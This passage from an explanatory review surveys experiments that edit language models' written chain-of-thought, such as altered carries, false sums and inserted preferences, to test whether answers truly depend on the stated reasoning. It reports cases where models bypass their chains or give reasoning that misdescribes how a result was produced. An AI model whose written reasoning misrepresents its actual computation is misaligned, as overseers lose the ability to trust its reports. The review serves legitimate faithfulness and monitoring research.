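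Tan is also unsure what a partial success rate means in theory. When a model answers correctly but doesn't behave as its chain implies, the test doesn't show how it got the answer. The internal states of these three models weren't public, so Tan suggests repeating the experiment on models that researchers can inspect and comparing edits to the text with interventions inside the network.

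## Later experiments that edit written reasoning

Other researchers have edited the written reasoning of many more models. In one experiment about three quarters of the edits carried through to the answer, but in another fewer than 4% did. Much of the difference seems to depend on how easily the model can recover the right number without the edited step.

### Two experiments from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote one sentence of each chain of thought to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. Each set of questions got a score from 0 to 1, which was higher when the mistakes changed more answers. Algebra word problems scored highest, at 0.52, and easy science questions lowest, at 0.07. The chain added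 little on the easy science questions, since the model got 96% of them right with or without one.

Multiple-choice answers make it hard to tell whether a model followed a mistake exactly. In one of these chains the mistake led to 6%, which wasn't among the options, so the model picked 4.67%. Tan's open-ended questions avoid this problem.

An informal experiment from the same year changed one random number by at most 3 in each of GPT-4's correct chains for GSM8K, then had GPT-4 rewrite the rest of the chain. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time, and 65% of the time on questions it couldn't solve without a chain. It probably restored the right number in the text it wrote after the edit and then used that, since ignoring its written working would not easily explain the 65%.

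### Problems that the model can't solve without a chain

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) chose problems that a model can hardly solve without writing out its working. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to do long multiplication by writing out every digit and carry. The model was almost always right when it used this working, but failed completely on larger numbers without it. They also trained it to find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers.

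They then replaced one number in the working with a random one of the same length, cut the text immediately after it, and let the model continue. As in Tan's test, an edit counted as successful only if the final answer matched a prediction calculated in advance. In one case, they raised a carry from 2 to 4, and the model's result for 8,493 × 7 changed from 59,451 to 59,471, as predicted. When the model multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers, 7,383 of 9,999 edits (74%) succeeded. The success rate was higher for the grid problems.

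About half of the 2,616 failures were shortcuts, mostly in multiplications by 0 or 1. For example, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7,967 × 1,000. The model adjusted the next digit but still gave the original result for that step, apparently by copying 7,967 instead of assembling the digits it had just written. Another 767 failures were mistakes in adding up the partial results. These mistakes don't show whether the model used the edited number.

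This is strong evidence of causal reliance, but the training encouraged that reliance. The model learned one fixed procedure from correct examples, none of which showed a mistake being noticed and corrected. A general-purpose model's training text includes many other ways to respond to a false sum.

Tan had suggested comparing edits to the text with interventions inside a model. Kudo and colleagues ran the internal interventions on open models, using the short arithmetic puzzles described earlier. They tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before the chain of thought began, their probes identified the final answer at most 26% of the time in each model. During the chain, the probes' accuracy rose to at least 93% in every model.

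Their interchange interventions on Qwen2.5 7B also showed where the model got each number. Swapping internal states changed the next value only when the swap was made at the equation the model was writing or at the latest earlier equation that contained what it needed. Once the model had written B = 5, it took the 5 from there and not from the question. A text edit can't locate the source of a number in this way. A swap also avoids the self-correction that complicates Tan's results, because it leaves no false sum in the text for the model to correct.

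### Easy and hard problems

The later experiment closest to Tan's test is in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, from September 2026. It starts with questions that a model has answered correctly in at least three steps, changes one step, removes everything after it and lets the model continue. It counts how often the final answer is wrong, without predicting an exact new answer.

On GSM8K, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave a wrong answer after 3.9% of numerical edits. On multistep arithmetic, a set of long calculations from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), it did so after 64.5%. Most of the effect on multistep arithmetic seems to come from the numbers themselves, because misleading sentences inserted into the same kind of problem produced wrong answers only 18.6% of the time. General disruption could still account for some of the wrong answers, since hard calculations are easy to upset.

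The experiment also covered Llama 3.1 8B and a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. The table gives the percentage of edits that led to a wrong answer. The edits for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and for BBH as a whole were misleading sentences.

| Model | GSM8K, numerical edits | MMLU | BBH overall | BBH multistep arithmetic, numerical edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% | 64.5% |
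| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% | about 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% | not reported |

The overall BBH figures are probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes marked correct words or option letters as wrong. In a random sample checked by hand, Gemma's rate on BBH was 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The arithmetic answers are whole numbers, which a program can score more reliably.

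*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* attributes the pattern to difficulty, with models bypassing their chains on easy problems and depending on them near the limit of their ability. Gemma's results on MMLU support this, since wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts while the format and types of edit stayed the same. But luck may explain part of the trend. Gemma got only 36% of the college mathematics questions right, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Many of its correct answers there were probably lucky, and almost any disturbance could have changed them.

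Difficulty, too, is only part of the explanation. In the paper's statistical model, it accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%. However, the hardest level in that analysis contains only numerical edits, which hides the 46-point gap between numerical edits and misleading sentences on multistep arithmetic. An edit seems to matter most when the problem is hard and the calculation needs the edited text.

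DeepSeek's model doesn't fit the trend. It solved only 20.2% of the BBH questions, about half as many as Llama, yet edits misled it far less often there. One proposed reason edits rarely misled it overall is that training for reasoning taught it to check its work. Alternatively, the edits may have come too late to matter, because they changed the numbered steps that the model writes after its main reasoning section. If that section was still in its context, the model could have copied the right values from there.

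### Why so few GSM8K edits misled Gemma

Gemma's rate of 3.9% looks hard to reconcile with Tan's success rates of 60% to 80% on the same dataset. Scoring can't explain the gap, because an answer that matches Tan's prediction is almost always a wrong answer to the original question, so Tan's stricter rule would leave Gemma's rate the same or lower it. The location of the cut can't explain the gap either, because both experiments cut the chain just after the edited step.

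Differences between the models don't clearly explain the results. Gemma solved 86.5% of the GSM8K questions, more than any of Tan's models, so it may have needed its chain less. Llama solved 55.3%, fewer than PaLM Bison did in 2023, yet edits misled it 12.4% of the time. Newer training may have made even modest models better at correcting mistakes.

The most likely explanation is that the experiments edited different things. Tan changed calculated results that a later step used. In the newer experiment, 78% of the GSM8K edits changed an operator, such as a plus to a minus. If such an edit leaves the old result in place, as in 5 − 3 = 8, a model that uses the written 8 will still get the right answer. Operator edits led to wrong answers 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.6% for number edits.

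The number edits could also be easy to undo. In the paper's example, someone buys 3 apples in the question but 7 in the edited step, so the model only has to look back at the question, whereas in Tan's test it has to redo a calculation. The newer experiment also picked steps by their position in the chain, so some of the edited numbers may not have mattered to the answer.

A third experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a GSM8K solution and changed the result of one calculation, as Tan did. Accuracy on 100 problems fell sharply for the small models:

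| Model | Accuracy with a correct beginning | Accuracy after one false result |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Both newer experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B. It lost 35 points in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment, but gave wrong answers after only 12.4% of the edits in the other. The comparison isn't exact, because Aravindan and Kejriwal used solutions from the dataset, while the other experiment used Llama's own chains and only questions it had already solved. Even so, the gap suggests that changing a calculated result is a much stronger test than changing an operator or a number copied from the question.

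Some examples show the small models following the false result exactly, which accuracy alone doesn't show. GPT-4o mini received the line 42 + 14 = 54, halved the 54 and answered 27, as a causal model would predict. Gemini 3 Flash received 40 − 7 = 89, called the 89 a typo and continued with 33. Its right answer came from rejecting the edit, as did GPT-3.5's corrected water price in Tan's test.

### Whether an edited chain is still the model's own

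Editing a chain of thought creates text that the model would probably never have written. If the model processes such text differently from its own, its response to an edit may be weak evidence of how it uses an unedited chain.

Some evidence suggests that models make this distinction. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own replies and one another's. Every model was more certain about each next word when reading its own. This effect grew with model size, from almost nothing at about 2 billion parameters to a clear gap at about 70 billion. They also found that unexpected words made a model less certain about what came next, and an edited number is usually unexpected. But they swapped whole replies, so the effect of changing one number inside a model's own chain could be much smaller.

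Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text about trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, into models' own turns. When the text contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model identified it as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never identified text it had written itself as foreign. When the inserted text was in its reasoning, the model moved away from the inserted view 49% of the time, often without identifying the text as foreign.

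Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models identified the text, while a mismatch in content mainly affected whether they resisted it. Changing a single number leaves the style intact, so a model is more likely to resist the edit because the number is wrong than because it detects another author. This is a guess, because the study used preference questions and didn't test arithmetic.

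The objection matters more for low success rates, because if models give less weight to text that seems foreign, experiments with edits will underestimate how much they rely on their own chains. This could help explain why large recent models follow so few edits, but not why Bison followed 80% of Tan's. Foreign text is also realistic for some uses, as when a model continues from a search result or another model's work.

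### Breaking a right step and repairing a wrong one

Tan edited only correct chains, so every edit introduced an error. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) also tested edits that corrected errors. Its 12 models filled in an intermediate structure, such as a grading checklist or a record of a program's variables, and then gave an answer. A fixed rule determined the right answer for any version of the structure, much as in Tan's causal models. Somov and colleagues either introduced an error into a correct structure or corrected a wrong one, and then asked the model for a new answer.

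The models generally followed the harmful edits more often than the repairs. This is discouraging for efforts to fix a model's answer by correcting its working, and it suggests that Tan's success rates might not carry over to repairs. The two kinds of edit involved different questions, since a repair is possible only where the model had made a mistake. If the questions with repairs were harder, the difficulty effect described above would predict more reliance on the structure, which would make the result more surprising.

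Again, how often the model's answer agreed with its written reasoning was a poor guide to how much the model relied on that reasoning. On a task about tracing computer code, Qwen3 235B's answers agreed with its own record of the variables 74% of the time. After the record was edited, its new answers agreed with the edited version only 17% of the time. On the grading task, the same model's answers agreed with the checklist 83% of the time both before and after the edits. The model could trace the code without its written record, but it couldn't easily work out a grade without the checklist.

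Part of the problem was that the models made calculation errors. When they could pass their structure to a tool that applied the rule for them, most of the gap between agreement before and after the edits disappeared. Similar errors may explain Command's mistakes in Tan's test. Using a tool also changes what the experiment measures, because the tool's output depends on the structure by design.

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues built on Tan's mapping of reasoning steps to causal nodes, but they used it to choose worked examples for prompts rather than to measure causal reliance.

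### Using a number and describing where it came from

All the text edits above test whether the answer depends on the chain. A faithful chain must also describe the calculation that produced it, and a successful edit can't show that it does. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 2 to 4, the product changed to match, which showed that the model used the carry but not how it had arrived at the original 2. It might have multiplied the digits as the chain described, or recalled the result from training.

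An edit that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't settle whether the chain is accurate either because, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* acknowledges, a model can bypass an accurate chain. Kudo and colleagues looked inside their models, but they too studied only what the answer depends on, not what produces the chain.

Edits can still expose some false descriptions. In the multiplication by 1,000, the chain describes the result as assembled from separate digits, but the model kept the same result after one digit was edited. To find out whether a step that passes the test also describes the calculation accurately, researchers would have to intervene on the calculation inside the network and check whether the written step changes with it.
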